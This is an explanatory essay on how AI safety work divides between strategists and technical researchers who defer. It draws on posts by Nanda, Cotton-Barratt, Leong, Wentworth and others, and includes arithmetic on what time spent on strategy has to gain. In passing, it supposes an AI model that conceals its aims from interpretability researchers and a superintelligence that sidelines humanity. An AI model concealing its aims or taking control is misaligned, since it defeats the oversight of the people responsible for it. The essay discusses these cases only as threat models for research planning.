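# Does every AI safety researcher need to be a strategist? Dividing the work between strategists and technical contributors who defer

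## What the question is and why AI safety asks it

AI safety is the field of research, engineering and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. People in the field disagree about how large the danger is, when it will arrive and which kinds of work reduce it. They also disagree about whether everyone in the field needs to work out answers to these questions, or only a few people whose conclusions the rest can use.

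Suppose a mathematician writes decent code and has a friend whose small AI safety team wants her. She could join tomorrow, but she has no worked-out view of timelines (when AI will match people at most intellectual work), of how hard alignment is (getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend) or of governance (the laws, treaties and company rules that constrain developers). Her position is not unusual. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, an academic mathematician describes explaining the risk of extinction from AI to colleagues, who a year earlier had responded with incredulous stares. Now they stare and then ask, "So what should I do now?", and the writer admits to having no good answer.

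She could spend six months working out her own view of the whole problem first, or she could start on Monday on a problem picked by somebody she trusts. This is a career decision for her, but it also raises the question of how the field should divide its labour. Much of the disagreement falls between two remarks made under *PSA we can do better*, a post urging people in AI safety to think harder about what they work on. A commenter suggested that "not everyone needs to be a strategist" and that the field might have room for people who take their direction from others. Someone replied, "Sure, not everyone", but added that more people should probably have better strategic judgement than now do.

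### The terms

Strategy here means judging, for AI safety as a whole, which risks matter most, which plans could work, and therefore which work is worth doing. A career guide from about 2022 by BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs AI safety courses, describes several kinds of strategy research. Some is close to reporting, such as tracking the semiconductor supply chain, some is forecasting, and some is about what high-level plan a government or company should follow. A strategist spends much of their time on such questions, and their conclusions guide what others work on. A technical contributor does research or engineering on a defined problem, whether or not they chose it through their own strategic reasoning. The same person can be both a strategist and a technical contributor.

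A threat model is a specific account of how AI could cause a catastrophe. A commenter under *If you don't feel deeply confused about AGI risk* offers a short one. Suppose someone builds a system that is smarter than any living person, pursues goals, learns from experience and costs little to copy. Human labour then becomes a poor use of resources, people no longer understand what is going on, and whoever or whatever is in charge does not need them. At best, the commenter thinks, humans live on as well-loved pets. The argument assumes that people cannot control anything much smarter than themselves, and other commenters attacked that assumption. Such a system is usually called a superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models.

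A theory of change is the chain of steps by which a piece of work is meant to reduce the risk. For interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, one possible chain is that researchers learn to read a model's inner workings, they catch a model concealing its aims, and the lab then holds back the release. Any step can fail; for example, the lab might release the model anyway. Buck Shlegeris (2020) recalls in *Some thoughts on deference and inside view models* that when he asked an AI safety researcher how a project would make powerful systems easier to align if it went as well as possible, the researcher had not really thought about it.

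An inside view is a belief that rests on one's own understanding of the arguments. The mathematician has an inside view of the threat model above if she can rebuild it on a blank page and point to its weakest step. (Forecasters use the phrase differently, for reasoning from the details of a case instead of from base rates.)

The alternative is deference, which means adopting a conclusion because someone else holds it, without having fully checked the reasons. A researcher who expects human-level AI within five years because a forecaster she admires expects it is deferring. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2022), in *Deferring*, separates two motives. In epistemic deference, one person follows another who seems better placed to know, as a patient follows a doctor. In deference to authority, one person goes along with another because of a social or formal agreement, as when a guest helping with dinner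 cuts the carrots the host's way despite preferring another. The two are easy to confuse at work. Cotton-Barratt warns that people can adopt an employer's operating assumption and come to believe it without noticing.

### Deference comes in degrees

Neel Nanda's slides *Forming Inside Views on AI Safety (Without Stress!)* open with two extremes. One person has a deep argument from first principles for why AI safety matters and understands every step and all its implications. The other thinks it matters because Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the danger, says so, and feels no need to know more. Nanda, an interpretability researcher, calls the pair a caricature and both positions ridiculous. He concludes that "we can never fully not defer," because AI timelines alone draw on economics, AI hardware, international relations, finance, deep learning and politics, and people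 who have thought about them for much longer still disagree.

What a person can do is zoom in. Nanda starts from the belief that it is valuable to work on reducing existential risk from AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly human-level ability across the board), and breaks it into four claims:

1. AGI will probably arrive within 50 years.
2. By default it will likely want to do something catastrophic.
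3. If it wants to, it will likely succeed.
4. People can do things today that make this outcome less likely.

The claim about arrival can then be split into three smaller claims: that a good enough language model would be as intelligent as a human, that current techniques will keep improving with more data and computing power, and that there will be enough computing power by 2070. (The slides are some years old, and 2070 is now a late date in this debate.) Each round of splitting replaces one large claim taken on trust with several smaller ones, though some black boxes always remain.

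Shlegeris compares those boxes to the "sorry" in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A user can type "sorry" in place of a missing step, and Lean carries on as if the step were there. The user can begin with the whole theorem as one "sorry", split it into three, and fill them in one at a time. Shlegeris wants people to know where the sorrys are in their case for working on AI safety. Someone might justify one step with "because Nick Bostrom says so", referring to the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*. That person can go on believing the conclusion, but now knows what kind of outside information should change their mind.

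Nanda gives four separate reasons to form an inside view. The first is to have true beliefs, which Nanda thinks is harder than it looks and overrated as a reason. The second is motivation, which matters a great deal to some people. The third is research skill, which Nanda calls "very important" but separate from being right about the big picture. The last is the health of the community, because beliefs that pass from person to person can look like independent agreement. Nanda once felt obliged to find the "one true agenda" before graduating, and almost gave up on the field. According to the slides, newcomers do not need an inside view to work on AI safety.

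For the community, the worry is correlated error, a mistake that many people share because they drew on the same source. In *The problem of graceful deference*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2025) suggests that AGI timelines may be an example. Most resources for reducing the risk are allocated on the presumption that AGI is less than a decade away. Benson-Tilsen thinks this consensus is somewhat overconfident and has less independent support than it appears to, since many who hold it took it from others. The proposed remedy is for people who defer to say so and name whom they follow, so that critics can answer that person's argument. People would still defer on some questions, since a person can become expert on almost any small set of questions, but not on most of the questions that matter to them.

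### Four things a person can defer on

"I defer" is an incomplete statement until the speaker adds on what. The mathematician has at least four questions in front of her, and arguments about deference often run them together:

- what to believe about the risk;
- which problem to work on;
- how to do the work;
- whether to take part in a given institution at all.

She can answer some of these herself and leave others to somebody else. Suppose she reads for a month, decides that the danger is real, finds that she cannot rank the research problems, and takes the one her friend's team needs done. She has formed her own belief about the risk and deferred on the choice of problem. Cotton-Barratt would encourage this. He argues that people should be happy to take jobs to help with an agenda they do not fully share, while keeping their own opinions and looking out for a better fit. Otherwise, he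 argues, a field that needs coordination will get it by pressing people to agree, which does more damage to their judgement. Deferring on method is even more common, since almost any newcomer to a research area lets a supervisor say which experiments are worth running.

Conversely, an outsider may firmly believe that nobody should build superintelligence but have no idea which research would help prevent it.

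Deciding whether to work for an institution is different from deciding which technical problem to work on. A safety team at a frontier lab may do excellent work while the lab builds the systems that the threat models describe. According to *PSA we can do better*, technical newcomers often see Anthropic or Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, as the places to do "the most impactful work", mistaking popularity for impact when the merits of going there are very much in dispute. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* describes leading mathematicians leaving for OpenAI without having given extinction risk five minutes' thought. A mathematician could reasonably trust a lab's research lead on which theorem would be useful but not on whether to work for the lab.

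### Why this field and not others

Researchers in most sciences rarely ask these questions. A chemist can be productive without a theory of why chemistry matters, because earlier generations settled which problems are important and which methods are sound, and because experiments show fairly soon whether an idea is right. A student who defers to the textbook relies on judgements that have held up under a lot of testing.

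AI safety has much less of this to inherit. People in the field often call it pre-paradigmatic, a term derived from Thomas Kuhn's account of how sciences form around shared paradigms. They mean that it has no agreed problems, methods or standards of success. *A newcomer's guide to the technical AI safety field* says that there is no universally agreed description of the alignment problem. *Pre-paradigmatic*, by Dovetail, a research group that works on the theory of agents, says that researchers do broadly agree on a cluster of phenomena and problems, though they lack the concepts to deal with them. Cotton-Barratt recommends deferring in the early stages of learning an established body of knowledge, but leaves pre-paradigmatic areas out of that advice and admits to being more confused about them.

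Researchers disagree even about how hard the central problem is. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit a safety job because current strategies seemed good enough and there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, thinks researchers are still working "on easy mode" because today's models are not really superhuman. Yudkowsky still fears there will not be time to learn from mistakes. A newcomer who wants to defer on this question needs some strategic judgement to choose which of them to defer to.

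AI safety also lacks feedback on some of its questions. In *Good Research Takes are Not Sufficient for Good Strategic Takes*, Nanda points out that reasoning about the long term has to rely on past trends and analogies, so it can be hard to tell whether one is talking nonsense. Researchers running interpretability experiments find out much more often when they are wrong. The field's overall direction is therefore less settled than the daily work in some areas.

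Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, remarks in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that someone who expects AGI to take off within two years may feel there is no time to write papers. The same person may feel there is no time to spend six months reading about strategy. But if time is short, there is also less time to recover from working on the wrong thing, so urgency alone does not determine what the mathematician should do.

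The question hardly came up for a long while. The field's pioneers began before deep learning took off, and arguing about strategy was a large part of the small group's work, even if many of them followed Yudkowsky's lead. Then the field grew along with the technology. Roughly 400 people worked full time at AI safety organisations in 2022, and 1,100 in 2025. Many newcomers now enter through fellowships of 8 to 12 weeks, typically under a mentor who already has a research agenda. One commenter under *PSA we can do better* relays that MATS, a large fellowship programme, tried a strategy curriculum and found that fellows preferred to do the empirical research they had come for. The work has been divided further inside the labs, where Arb Research's review of the field lists separate safety teams for interpretability, oversight, pretraining and robustness, among others. Full-time strategists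 were scarce. BlueDot Impact's guide quotes one expert's estimate that fewer than 20 people worked on big-picture AI strategy across all organisations with more than one member.

So a division of labour already exists. Commenters under *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* disagree about whether this is bad. One argues that the most strategically able people saw the problem early and joined first, so average strategic ability has fallen with each new wave. Another doubts that the average matters, because people solve most problems by organising many technically competent workers behind a few with unusual strategic ability. The reply was that even the early group fell far short of the strategic ability this would require.

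Nobody has tested directly which side is right, and it is hard to see how anyone could. A proper test would randomly assign researchers to form their own strategic views or to defer, and then measure how much each group had reduced the chance of a catastrophe that can happen at most once. The available evidence is indirect. Formal models show how a community might best divide its effort among rival approaches, given assumptions about how good those approaches are. In group experiments, people copy one another on tasks with known answers, but strategic questions have no known answers. Forecasting records help show how far to trust anyone's judgement about the future. Surveys and interviews show what people in the field think, and sometimes how little they agree. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 people, reported more opposition to the standard views than the interviewer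 expected. There are also historical cases of technical workers who left the direction to others, but their institutions and the pressures on them only partly resemble those of AI safety.

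## The case for researchers who leave strategy to others

Neel Nanda took his first permanent job in AI safety in much the same position as the mathematician whose friend wants to hire her. As a final-year undergraduate, he accepted that AI was dangerous on what he calls heuristic arguments, roughly that something smarter than us is scary, and he had a safe career in quantitative finance to fall back on. He spent a year on three internships, at the Future of Humanity Institute, DeepMind and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). He then joined Anthropic to work on interpretability with Chris Olah, unsure whether it was the best of his offers. Some months in, he was still confused about, or deferring to others on, large parts of how the work would reduce the risk. He did not think this limited his short-term impact much. He expected that he could have left within a few months without hard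 feelings if the work had looked useless.

Nanda told this story in 2022 in *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*. A shorter follow-up, *Concrete Advice for Forming Inside Views on AI Safety*, opens by claiming that people often wildly overrate inside views. Nanda met a researcher at OpenAI who had started without clear views and formed them gradually while working, and this helped him get past the search for the "one true agenda".

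This is one career, and it went well. People who took a job on trust and spent three years on a dead end probably write fewer posts about it. Nanda also came to see his own bet differently. By 2025 he was running the interpretability team at Google DeepMind and had stopped hoping that the field would fully reverse-engineer AI models, though he still saw interpretability as one useful tool among many. A newcomer probably couldn't have worked that out just by thinking about it beforehand, which is a point in favour of starting.

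### Research skill and strategic skill

Nanda's 2025 post on research takes and strategic takes gives a more general reason not to expect strategy from everyone, which is that strategic questions provide little feedback. Some researchers thrive on feedback and do much worse without it. They form bad views of the big picture and keep them, "because there's never enough evidence to convince them otherwise". If so, a very good researcher can be a poor strategist and never find out, so the field should not assume that a good experimenter can also set its direction.

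Research and strategy also draw on different knowledge. Knowing how to write efficient code to run a trained model matters a great deal in research but hardly at all in strategy. A strategist needs some idea of whether a government will start a Manhattan Project for AGI, which companies are likely to get there first, and how much labs will give up to make a system safe. Nanda points out that most researchers, himself included, were not selected for knowing such things.

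He calls a research record weak evidence of strategic skill in the post's summary, but moderate evidence, though far from sufficient, in the body. Ground-breaking work, such as Olah's early research on circuits inside neural networks, is stronger evidence, especially if the person does it several times, since once could be luck. But it mainly shows that someone can pursue an ambitious research goal, which is a separate ability from choosing goals that will matter when AGI arrives.

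This argument excuses the researcher from strategy, but it also rules out the person she would most naturally defer to. Nanda wrote the post because audiences at his interpretability talks kept asking him about the big picture and took his answers too seriously. The mathematician makes the same mistake if she adopts her team leader's view of the whole problem because the team leader writes good papers.

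In 2022 Nanda had been more relaxed about deferring. It did not seem hard to him to find people who were smarter than he was and had thought about a question for longer, and to believe them, especially if he averaged several of their views. But in the same post he suggests asking whether an expert would know if they were wrong. He is more comfortable disagreeing with moral philosophers than with algebraic geometers, because mathematicians find out whether their proofs work. By that test AI strategists are more like moral philosophers, so there is less reason to defer to them.

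Readers of the 2025 post asked how anyone can tell who is good at strategy. Nanda had no great answer. He looks for a record of non-trivial predictions that came true, and for people whose models of the world seem coherent, though coherence produces more false positives. He also gives credit to people, including Buck Shlegeris and Olah, whose positions on interpretability he once thought wrong or ridiculous but later accepted. A newcomer can look up forecasting records, but needs expertise in the subject to recognize that an odd position was right. One reader concluded that most people can do little better than rely on a researcher's authority, since even other researchers cannot reliably identify good strategists. The reply was that trusting everyone somewhat less may not change whom a person listens to, but it should make them much less certain.

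If strategy gives as little feedback as Nanda thinks, that counts against amateur strategists, but it also lowers the value of deferring to professional ones. Specialisation usually helps because specialists improve with practice. A surgeon who performs the same operation every week, for example, sees which patients recover. With little feedback, full-time strategists may not become much better at strategy than thoughtful part-timers. They will know more, since they can learn facts about chips, treaties and companies without feedback, and Nanda agrees that time spent on the problem helps. He adds that people's opinions largely reflect whom they talk to most.

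Nanda still thinks researchers should spend a fair amount of time on strategy, particularly those who lead research, and he tries to do so himself. He recommends that everyone else learn many people's views well enough to argue each of them coherently, and then combine them in some way. That takes less work than building a view from scratch, but a good deal more than taking the team leader's word.

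### What a fifth of the week has to buy

Strategy takes time away from research. Suppose a researcher spends a fraction *f* of her time on strategy, and this multiplies the value of each remaining hour by *g*. Her research becomes more valuable overall only if (1 − *f*) × *g* is greater than 1, so *g* must exceed 1/(1 − *f*). If she spends a fifth of her time on strategy, *g* must exceed 1/0.8, or 1.25, so strategy has to make each remaining hour more than 25% more valuable.

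| Share of time spent on strategy | Rise in the value of the remaining hours needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 11.1% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 50% | 100% |

Nanda suggests that researchers spend about 10% of their time on strategy in the long run, and more at the start of their careers, when they make the big decisions. Whether the mathematician should spend six months reading about strategy depends on how much working time she expects to have left. Six months is 5% of ten years. If she thinks her work can matter for only two more years, it is 25%, and the reading must make her later work a third more valuable to make up for the lost time.

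Whether a gain of 25% is plausible depends on how good her choice of problem would have been anyway. Nanda has a relevant toy example, though he uses it for a different purpose. In it, ten good AI safety researchers all believe different things, and only one of them is right. He argues that a newcomer should pick one at random and commit fully, because that produces much more research than giving each view a tenth of her belief and never exploring any of them in depth.

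But in this example, strategic thinking would only have to improve a newcomer's odds slightly to be worth the time. Picking at random gives her a 10% chance of joining the right agenda. If she first spends a fifth of her time comparing the ten, she breaks even once her chance reaches 12.5%, because 0.8 × 12.5% is 10%. But her chance at random is 60% if six of the ten agendas are sound and equally valuable, and she then has to raise it to 75%. If eight are sound, she has to reach certainty to break even. The argument for saving time by deferring is therefore strong if a trusted adviser usually picks well, and weak if most of the field's work is misdirected, which is itself a disputed strategic question.

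Even a small improvement may not be achievable, though. Nanda compares forming an inside view to doing a PhD, which takes several years and gives someone an inside view of only one research area. He thinks whether AGI is an existential risk is a harder question than most thesis topics. He was still very confused after more than a year of full-time safety research. A beginner might also reason her way from the right agenda to a wrong one, and we have to count those cases as losses in the sum.

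Strategic thinking can help a researcher do the same project better as well as switch to another. A researcher makes many small decisions each day, and Nanda thinks she needs a good conceptual framework to make them well. But he says she can borrow one from a mentor, as he did from Olah, and absorb it over time. To that extent, a technical contributor gets the benefit without spending hours on strategy.

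The calculation is a reason against making strategy a permanent part of everyone's week, and against long preparation before a first job, but it is little reason against a short look at the big picture. One commenter under Nanda's 2022 post noted that a career lasts about 80,000 hours and suggested spending a few dozen of them forming an inside view, even at the risk of ending up "super confused". Forty hours is 0.05% of such a career and about 1% of two working years, so almost any improvement in the choice of problem would justify the time.

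The demand for an inside view may also put people off the field altogether, as it nearly did Nanda. If it drives away one in five people who would have done good work, the field loses about as much research as if the demand took a fifth of everybody's time, and the people who stay would again have to become 25% more productive to make up for the loss. Nobody seems to have counted how many leave for this reason.

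### Who supplies the benefit

The calculation above covers only the researcher's own work. Her thinking may also help others, by finding a mistake in a popular argument or stopping a false belief from spreading. In Nanda's example of how such a belief spreads, he works on something because Alice thinks it matters. Bob is sceptical of Alice alone, but sees that two people believe it and works on it even harder. Charlie then sees three people who believe it. Nanda considers this a legitimate worry but would not give it more than 5% of his effort.

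A commenter under the 2022 post thought he undervalued it. The commenter wrote that the arguments for the long-term importance of AGI safety had been pretty underdeveloped about two years earlier, but that many more people had since published their inside views and the arguments were in much better shape.

The answer was that the total benefit may well have been large, but that it might be small per person when divided among everyone who tried. Even that average overstates the benefit that matters to a newcomer, because the practical question is what the field would lose if the people least enthusiastic about forming inside views stopped trying. If a few people supply most of the benefit, and those most willing to give up are the least likely to be among them, the field would lose little. Suppose a hundred people form their own views and five of them supply nine-tenths of the improvement.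 The average contribution is 1% of the total, but the other ninety-five supply only about a tenth of 1% each.

The person who answered was "not confident in the above", and the original commenter also ended up not very confident either way.

Most of this depends on whether reluctance is a sign of low ability, and Nanda's history suggests that it can be an unreliable one. He was anxious and, by his own account, bad with uncertainty, yet he went on to lead a research team and to write about strategy in a way that many people in the field found useful. A rule excusing those who find the exercise most unpleasant would have excused him early. It is also hard to know in advance which few people will do valuable strategic work, and one way to find them is to let many people try for a while.

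Some of the benefit does not require everyone to form an inside view. Nanda tries to separate what he believes from his own reasoning from what he believes after taking other people's opinions into account. If Alice's followers did this openly, Bob would know he was seeing one opinion, not two. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's proposal that people who defer should name whom they follow would work the same way.

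A commenter in the discussion, a former CHAI graduate student, could not immediately think of anyone who had done great safety work independently without an inside view, but said that people without one did contribute to projects under mentors who had one. Nanda agreed, and said he would give pretty different advice to someone attempting independent research. The case for deferring is therefore much stronger for the mathematician if she joins her friend's team than if she takes a grant to work alone.

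People who direct others are a harder case. Nanda thinks community builders, who recruit and advise newcomers, don't need inside views on hard technical questions. A LessWrong administrator replied from experience that some of these roles do need such views, because retreats and offices have limited places and somebody must decide which projects get them. Leong, who turned to community building because alignment felt hard, similarly concluded that doing it well "doesn't remove the need to place bets" on what a solution will look like. An organiser who guesses wrong can waste a whole cohort's time, while a technical contributor mostly wastes her own.

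### Too many amateur strategists

Strategy might waste a researcher's time, and some people in the field think that widespread attempts at it could also do harm.

The worry came up in late 2022 under a post that urged alignment researchers to "buy time" by delaying AGI or making labs more cautious. The post called for 40–60% of alignment researchers to do this, up from an estimated 20% or so. Its examples were tests that might persuade a lab to postpone a release, papers that demonstrate how systems go wrong, and direct conversations with lab staff. It argued that great alignment research depends on a few exceptional people, whereas many ordinary researchers could help buy time.

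They also argued that delaying AGI gives every alignment researcher more time. With roughly 400 people in the field, as there were in 2022, someone who delays AGI by one working day gains 400 days of research, more than a year and a half of one person's work. This makes strategic action look like an excellent use of an average researcher's time, but an intervention that backfires and speeds up AGI by a day loses just as much research.

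Oliver Habryka and Jan Kulveit were among the critics. One critic expected the advice to make the world a lot worse if more people followed it, and was "very terrified" of a community of 10,000 people all trying such interventions. The same critic considered buying time a top candidate for their own work, but objected to how many people would be doing it and to who they would be, above all people who were not among the best thinkers about AI and had not built detailed models of the problem. Such people might exaggerate or lie to gain political influence, or might lead lab staff to think that existing techniques had already aligned language models. Another critic thought the field badly needed people who understood both the technical and the strategic problem, and that an influx of people who understood neither could easily do harm.

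One argument for leaving strategy to others is that strategic interventions affect everyone working on the problem, so mistakes do a lot of damage. Inexperienced people make more mistakes, and the more people act independently, the more likely it is that one of them does something irreversible, a problem theorists call the unilateralist's curse. On this view, most researchers should stay with technical work.

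The authors had themselves warned of serious downside risks and said that many of their proposals would work only if people carried them out extremely well. One participant who shared the critics' fears replied that a beginner has to start somewhere, and that the field must not rule out policy and strategy. Another doubted that the existing experts were far ahead, and thought that people were mostly confused about governance and that a newcomer could contribute without reading much of the earlier work.

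The argument also proves less than it seems to, because it is about acting on a strategic view. It supports a high bar for approaching labs and governments on behalf of the field, but a technical contributor who reads about governance for a month and then chooses a different experiment has not lobbied a government or misinformed a lab. Part of the critics' complaint was that people would act without having thought enough. Several participants supported a modest amount of study, and one suggested about ten hours of reading and ten of conversation before trying to contribute to strategy.

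### A few people responsible for everything

The last argument is about temperament. In *Path to Victory*, Chris Leong (2026) draws on his experience of co-leading the Sydney AI Safety Fellowship to propose a division of labour for the field. He does not expect a central authority ever to assign the tasks, and thinks one would probably make things worse. People differ in ability and in how much they are willing to sacrifice. A few can take what he calls heroic responsibility for the whole problem, which means treating anything nobody else is going to solve as their job. He thinks everyone else should pick one thing they can do well, so that others can build on their results or one of the few can shape them into a working plan.

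Leong says he is one of the people who cannot take responsibility for the whole problem, and that he was fooling himself when he thought he could. He warns that taking on too much will crush a person and may harm others too. His claim differs from Nanda's, because a researcher might have excellent strategic judgement and still be unable to live with that much responsibility.

But Leong still expects the majority to think about strategy. He warns against settling for a small contribution when a better option would take no more effort, and he wants people to review their plans at sensible intervals. He cites the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who thinks that someone who chooses a subproblem badly will produce something "completely worthless" rather than a small contribution. Wentworth recommends work that would be useful however the main problem gets solved, or subproblems that any solution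 must deal with. Recognising either takes some strategic judgement. The Sydney AI Safety Fellowship itself advertised for technical researchers, governance thinkers and entrepreneurs with "good strategic judgement".

A footnote to the post uses a borrowed distinction between walls and bridges. Each brick improves a wall a little, while a bridge is useless until it is complete. If AI safety is like a wall, specialists can add to it without knowing much about the rest, but if it is like a bridge, someone has to make sure that no section is missing. Leong is particularly worried about gaps that people wrongly believe are covered, so he asks contributors to be open about what their work leaves out, including blind spots they only suspect. He admits that this is a lot to ask, because people have trouble seeing their blind spots and even more trouble admitting to them.

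Leong also acknowledges that the split into two groups is a simplification, since a person can take full responsibility for one part of the problem. When a reader suggested treating it as a continuum, he answered that there is always a trade-off between simplicity and nuance. Another reader could not see what the plan was, and Leong granted that "meta-plan" might be more precise. The revised text of *Path to Victory* adds that things will not go well if everything depends on a limited number of heroes. Leong is most persuaded by the criticism that the plan would have suited the world of 2022.

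He also asks what would follow if a significant share of AI safety work were doing net harm, and leaves the question open. This is probably the most damaging possibility on his list, because skilled work on a harmful project increases the harm, and a contributor who has agreed to focus on one thing is less likely to notice it.

Nanda would like every researcher with an idea for an agenda to get funding and enough people to carry it out, even where he thinks the agenda is worthless. He thinks newcomers who pick the agenda that suits them best and defer on the rest are a good way to supply those people. Raymond Douglas (2026), in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, gives a reason to doubt that this spreads newcomers sensibly across agendas. Because AI safety has no single strategy, people sort themselves by local incentives and the pressures around them, and Douglas thinks these pull too many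 towards cooperation with frontier labs and too few towards holding them to account in public. Newcomers prize mentors who work at labs, and Douglas has heard of people who apply to safety fellowships mainly as a fast route into a lab. Much of this evidence is personal impression. Still, if Douglas is right, the job market in practice determines what many people work on, even though they believe they are deferring to strategists.

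Leong expects a narrower task to be easier to bear, but an example in David Africa's *Heroism in AI Safety* (2026) suggests that it may not always be. Africa uses "heroism" for what happens when people become convinced that they stand in the path of an indifferent predator. One example is a lone researcher who works until 2 a.m. on a set of tests for AI models, thinking "if I miss this, nobody will catch it". Another is the intoxication of belonging to a thousand or so people who know about the danger and are holding it back. The lone researcher has the kind of defined technical problem that Leong recommends to the majority, but still feels responsible for the whole problem of AI safety.

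## The case for every researcher examining the big picture

A chemist can do useful work without asking why chemistry matters, but a safety researcher can't, according to the 2026 post that told AI safety fellows they ought to feel confused about AGI risk. She wants to make a catastrophe less likely, and an experiment can succeed without doing that. If she can't say why alignment is hard, she won't know whether a successful experiment has reduced the risk.

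The author accepts that people can get by for a while on recommendations from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, and Coefficient Giving, a large funder. But the author thinks relying on them limits what people can achieve, and that the researchers who achieve most built their own models of the problem and found good work that others had missed. The author also predicts that as superintelligence gets closer, people will feel less able to stop and think, just when researchers most need to be able to change their minds.

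The comparison with chemistry is imperfect because a chemist at a drug company also works towards an outcome, usually by making molecules for a disease that somebody else chose. She doesn't need to question that choice because clinical trials eventually show the company whether it chose well. A safety team has no equivalent of a trial to show that it picked the wrong threat model, or at least not in time. So somebody has to check by reasoning that the project bears on the danger, but that doesn't mean everyone on the team has to.

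The claim about the most successful researchers also has a gap. People who formed their own view of the big picture and got it wrong are harder to notice, and the successful researchers may have been more able to begin with. The author is more confident about governance than about technical work, having talked mostly to governance fellows. That difference in confidence seems right, because governance researchers often produce recommendations, which a mistake about the big picture would directly affect, whereas a better way of detecting when a model is lying would be useful under several views of the risk.

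### Who keeps the real problem in view

Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, thinks the mathematician shouldn't rely on her team leader to do the checking, even if one person can do it for the whole team. Under the same post, he shared a recent farewell message to fellows on a programme run by PIBBSS and Iliad, two organisations that bring scientists and mathematicians into alignment research. He tells the fellows to keep in mind a full path from their work to a solution, and not to trust employers, mentors, colleagues or funders to do it for them, because "they won't". He says they should switch topic if a link in the reasoning fails.

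Gillen adds that in most fields a person's existing skills are the best guide to what to work on. In alignment, he thinks, newcomers can reach the frontier of a subfield fairly easily, so they should usually put a problem's importance ahead of how well it suits them. Nanda gives nearly the opposite advice, that researchers should pick the agenda that suits them best and defer on the rest. The programme's design was closer to Nanda's view. According to *PIBBSS research residency 2026*, residents would spend six weeks with a mentor on mathematics that built on their existing research. They would finish with a proposal that Iliad would help them send to funders, so a resident who decided in week four that the topic was wrong would have had little to send.

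The post on confusion describes similar pressures in fellowships generally. Eight to twelve weeks is barely enough to get a project going. Mentors usually want help with their own agenda, and a finished paper impresses an employer more than a better understanding of when alignment is hard. The most confused fellows are the least likely to say so, since it feels like admitting they don't belong. An older page on Issa Rice's wiki, *There is pressure to rush into a technical agenda*, covers some of the same problems. Newcomers see that everyone else already has an agenda, technical work carries extra prestige, and nobody keeps a central, current account of where people stand on the big uncertainties.

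These are participants' impressions, and the same author says that a decent number of mentors let fellows do roughly what they want. But a commenter on Nanda's 2025 post on strategic takes gives Gillen some support. The commenter recommends asking senior researchers whether they try hard to have good strategic views, because a lot of them will openly say that they don't. The mathematician may therefore be deferring to a team leader who has never claimed to have thought hard about strategy. She can find out in one conversation, which takes much less work than doing the thinking herself.

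Forming her own view wouldn't free her from these pressures either. If her next job depends on a project, she has as much reason to overrate it as her mentor, and less experience to correct the mistake. Gillen also concedes that the attitude he recommends is somewhat associated with becoming a crackpot. To guard against that, he wants fellows to break their plans into small steps, explain their ideas often, and help with other people's research as training for the real work. A newcomer who follows this advice might spend her first year much as a technical contributor would, though she would think of it differently.

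### Searching under the streetlight

Even a conscientious team leader might point her at the wrong problem if the whole field has drifted. In a December 2024 postmortem of the alignment field, John Wentworth argued that it had, and compared alignment researchers to the man in the old joke who looks for his lost keys under the streetlight because that is where he can see. Researchers may not intend to avoid the hard problems, but they try one, get nowhere, and move to something nearby where they can make progress. Newcomers then join whatever is producing results, and learn which problems are tractable but not which ones matter.

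Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, replied that new research directions often come from iterating on old ones. He wants the field to propose new candidate solutions as well as flesh out existing ideas, and considers such proposals a crucial part of the process. He also supports attempts to create new paradigms, but thinks this is quite hard. He thinks the field's best insights for new paradigms have largely come from other disciplines, such as economics, game theory, evolutionary biology and physics, rather than from the raw brilliance of physics postdocs.

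Kidd limits his claim about iteration to what he calls "on-paradigm" directions. Wentworth could accept it and still say that the important problems lie outside those directions. Kidd's reply is stronger if work on tractable problems gradually makes harder ones tractable, as when a tool built for one purpose turns out to help with a harder problem. A history of where the field's main directions came from would help settle this.

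Wentworth's remedy doesn't obviously require everyone to do strategy, either. He wanted the field to recruit people with the technical ability to attack the hard problems, such as physicists, and to give them separate venues. Something like this has since happened on a small scale. Iliad announced that it would select applicants for its autumn 2026 programmes on "estimated mathematical strength", and it offered fellows three months in London. A recruit chosen for mathematical ability may not be especially good at deciding which problems matter, in which case someone else has to steer her towards a hard problem worth solving.

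Wentworth and Kidd do agree on one exercise, the builder-breaker game. One player proposes a way to make an AI system safe, another looks for a way it would fail, and the first tries to fix the proposal. Kidd wants more people to learn the game and credits Wentworth with teaching a version of it at MATS. The game requires a researcher to think about a whole proposal. It also gives her some feedback, since a partner can often show her a flaw within the hour, though the feedback covers only failures that somebody can think of.

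### Problems that deference may put out of reach

In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (November 2025), Benson-Tilsen, posting as tsvibt, advises people who want to work on the problems Wentworth says the field avoids. Benson-Tilsen says they should assume that they already defer on many important questions. He calls this "normal, fine, and necessary", but thinks it will probably stop them from contributing much to the core of the problem. He recommends that they find out where they are deferring and start to doubt and investigate those points one at a time.

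Benson-Tilsen argues that background assumptions do the most damage because they determine what a person investigates in the first place. Someone might assume, for example, that studying a simple game-playing program will teach her about minds in general. He thinks people often leave such assumptions unexamined for years, and have built a research career on them by the time they look. He therefore advises researchers to ask the big questions early and often, and to treat the answers as provisional. He also warns against doubting for show. A newcomer who asks "alignment to what?" may just have picked the easiest assumption to question, and so avoided learning what somebody in the field was trying to teach her.

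Benson-Tilsen recommends playing builder-breaker on full proposals for a safe AGI before working on components. A researcher who works only on one component can assume that another part of the system will handle the difficult problem, and the researcher working on that part can assume the same. Benson-Tilsen compares this to a shell game. A team of technical contributors can make this mistake if none of them looks at the whole design.

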